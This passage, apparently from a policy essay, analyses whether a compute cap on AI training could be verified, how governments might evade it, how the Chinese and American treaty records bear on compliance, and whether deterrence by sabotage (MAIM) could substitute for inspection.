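| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 289 days | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 1.2 days | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.8 hours | Easy |

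A government could break the ban within a month using a thousand chips. They draw only about 0.7 megawatts before cooling, so it could hide them in an ordinary factory. Smuggled chips would be well suited to this because their owners do not appear in the manufacturer's sales records.

A higher cap would be easier to police. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the same thousand chips would need about eight years to reach it, and even 10,000 would need 289 days, which would give spies and satellites a good chance of finding them. Under an agreement to pace development, governments could set the cap near the present frontier and monitor only very large sites. But this would permit much more capable models than MIRI considers safe.

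### How a compute cap loses its grip

A cap on compute limits AI only as long as capable models need a lot of compute. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take 1/81 as much compute in four years, and the 16 chips in the example could train it in about 22 days instead of five years. A single advance can also cause a sudden drop. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

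This is why MIRI wants to ban research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. Such a ban is much harder to verify than a limit on data centers. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

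Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone cheating through secret research would eventually need a large cluster. Inspectors could check whether any monitored training run uses an unpublished technique, which would suggest secret research. This check would not catch a government that had also hidden a large data center.

Criminal penalties would deter most private researchers. Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level but calls the figure speculative. The penalties would not stop scientists whose government had ordered them to continue, which is what Washington and Beijing would fear most from each other.

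Distillation is another way around the cap. MIRI counts the operations that adjust a model's parameters, but apparently not those that an old but powerful open-weight model uses to write training examples. A developer could then train a smaller model on those examples and stay within the limit. Inspectors could test training data for AI-written text, but Scher notes that proving which data a developer used still requires more research. This check would not cover runs below 10²² FLOP.

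A cheat could also spread the chips across several buildings. Ten buildings with 16 chips each would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months if the chips could work together without losing speed, though today they would lose some because ordinary internet connections are slow. MIRI would count chips that work together as a single cluster wherever they are, and would ban research into training methods that make it easier to spread them out. Counting them together is sensible, but an inspector who found one of the ten buildings would see only a legal set of 16 chips.

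All these weaknesses get worse with time. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that as the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls, more countries and groups will be able to break an agreement. A compute cap is therefore better suited to a slowdown of a few years than to the decades MIRI has in mind, unless the ban on research works better than Scher can promise.

### Whether China would admit inspectors and keep its word

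No Chinese official appears to have offered to let foreigners into the country's data centers. Dong wants checks on AI to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". He also complains that American institutions write the safety standards for American companies' products and that Washington uses those standards to shut out competitors, so a Chinese negotiator would probably insist on helping to write the tests. Dong hopes that developers can use cryptography to prove how they used a model without revealing its weights. Keeping weights secret would matter to Americans too, since Anthropic delayed its latest training run partly to protect its weights from theft and would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors near its servers.

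China's treaty record is mixed, although ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes critics who say that Beijing has long been deceptive in arms control.

China has accepted foreign inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined when the treaty took effect in 1997, declared its former production sites and has since admitted inspectors hundreds of times. But those inspectors work for an international organization and mostly visit sites that China has declared, while MIRI's proposed inspectors would include Americans with the power to stop a Chinese training run. The US State Department says it cannot certify that China is complying with the treaty, because of Chinese research on drugs and toxins that could have military uses. This is a rival government's suspicion, and no challenge inspection has ever tested it.

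The nuclear test ban is the best precedent for a slowdown. China signed it in 1996 after 45 tests, when the United States had carried out more than 1,000. Beijing accepted a limit that kept it in a weaker position, and Salib expects it to refuse such a limit on AI. China has not ratified the treaty but has announced no test since signing. American officials have questioned since 2020 whether it has kept to the treaty's zero-yield standard. China also kept testing until two months before the treaty opened for signature, after Washington and Moscow had stopped. If it treated AI the same way, its developers would rush to finish their largest training runs before a slowdown began.

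China's record on the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, shows how cheating can be detected from abroad. China had promised to stop making CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010. Emissions rose again after 2012, and scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The central government probably did not order the cheating. It at first played down the problem but cracked down on illegal factories once foreigners had evidence, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. But foreign sensors could not detect a secret training run this way, because it releases no such gas.

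China's suspension of nuclear arms-control talks with the United States in July 2024 is more worrying. The two countries had held one round, in November 2023, and Beijing suspended the talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. China did not break an agreement, because the talks had not produced one. But inspectors monitoring an AI slowdown would have to be present all the time to be useful, and Beijing could expel them in the next dispute over Taiwan. Washington would then have to judge whether China was protesting or hiding a training run.

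### The American record

The United States has been less reliable about staying in agreements. It left the treaty limiting missile defenses in 2002 and the INF treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it. For Beijing, the most troubling precedent is the nuclear deal with Iran, to which China was also a party. The United States left that deal in 2018 even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

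America's record on the other treaties resembles China's more than most Americans would expect. The United States signed the nuclear test ban in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. It has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992, though in October 2025 Trump said he had ordered testing to resume on an equal basis with other countries. The United States kept its main promises under the Montreal Protocol, with exemptions for a pesticide that its farmers still wanted to use.

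MIRI cites the 1998 US law that implemented the chemical weapons treaty as a good example of a government making private companies comply. But the same law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. If China passed a similar law for data centers, American negotiators would say it made the slowdown agreement worthless. The United States also missed the treaty's final deadline for destroying its own chemical weapons by 11 years, finishing in 2023.

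The two countries' records suggest different safeguards. China has usually kept agreements when others could detect cheating, so Americans would want sensors and inspectors that do not depend on Chinese officials. The United States has tended to leave agreements openly, often after a change of president, so the Chinese would want leaving to be slow and difficult. MIRI's notice period addresses this concern, but an American president who had decided to leave would be unlikely to disable the country's data centers before leaving.

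### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people would rely on threats rather than inspectors. In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if a government saw a rival close to dominating the world through AI, it would sabotage the rival's project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Spies might corrupt a training run, hackers might attack a data center's power or cooling, and as a last resort missiles might destroy the building. If every government expects sabotage, none has much reason to rush to build superintelligence.

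This kind of deterrence has the advantage of needing no signatures, inspectors or agreement about what counts as safe, and the United States and China already have most of the necessary weapons. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the leading powers already deter each other in this way. It recommends that governments make the situation more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate and by building data centers away from cities.

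Critics, including analysts at the RAND Corporation, doubt that MAIM is comparable to nuclear deterrence. Under nuclear deterrence, governments threaten to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires a government to attack first, in peacetime, because it believes an AI system is about to become too powerful. The warning signs would be inside a company's servers, and recursive self-improvement might begin gradually, with no single event to mark its start. A government could therefore strike over a false alarm or find out too late. MAIM would still require verification, but spies would have to do it without the help of inspectors.

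Sabotage may also delay AI development only briefly. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but both still bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. AI projects would be harder to stop, because a developer can keep copies of a model in many places and resume work on other chips. China, unlike Iran, could also respond to an attack on its data centers with nuclear weapons.

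Salib and Simon Goldstein propose the less dangerous threat of throttling trade with China unless it accepts a mutual slowdown. Washington could increase the pressure in steps and remove it if China complied. But China can retaliate. In 2025 it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American factories need. Washington would also have to know whether China was complying before deciding whether to ease the pressure.

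Inspections could make deterrence by sabotage safer. A government suspicious of a data center could send someone to look inside instead of attacking it, and the data center's owners could prove they had nothing to hide if that were true.
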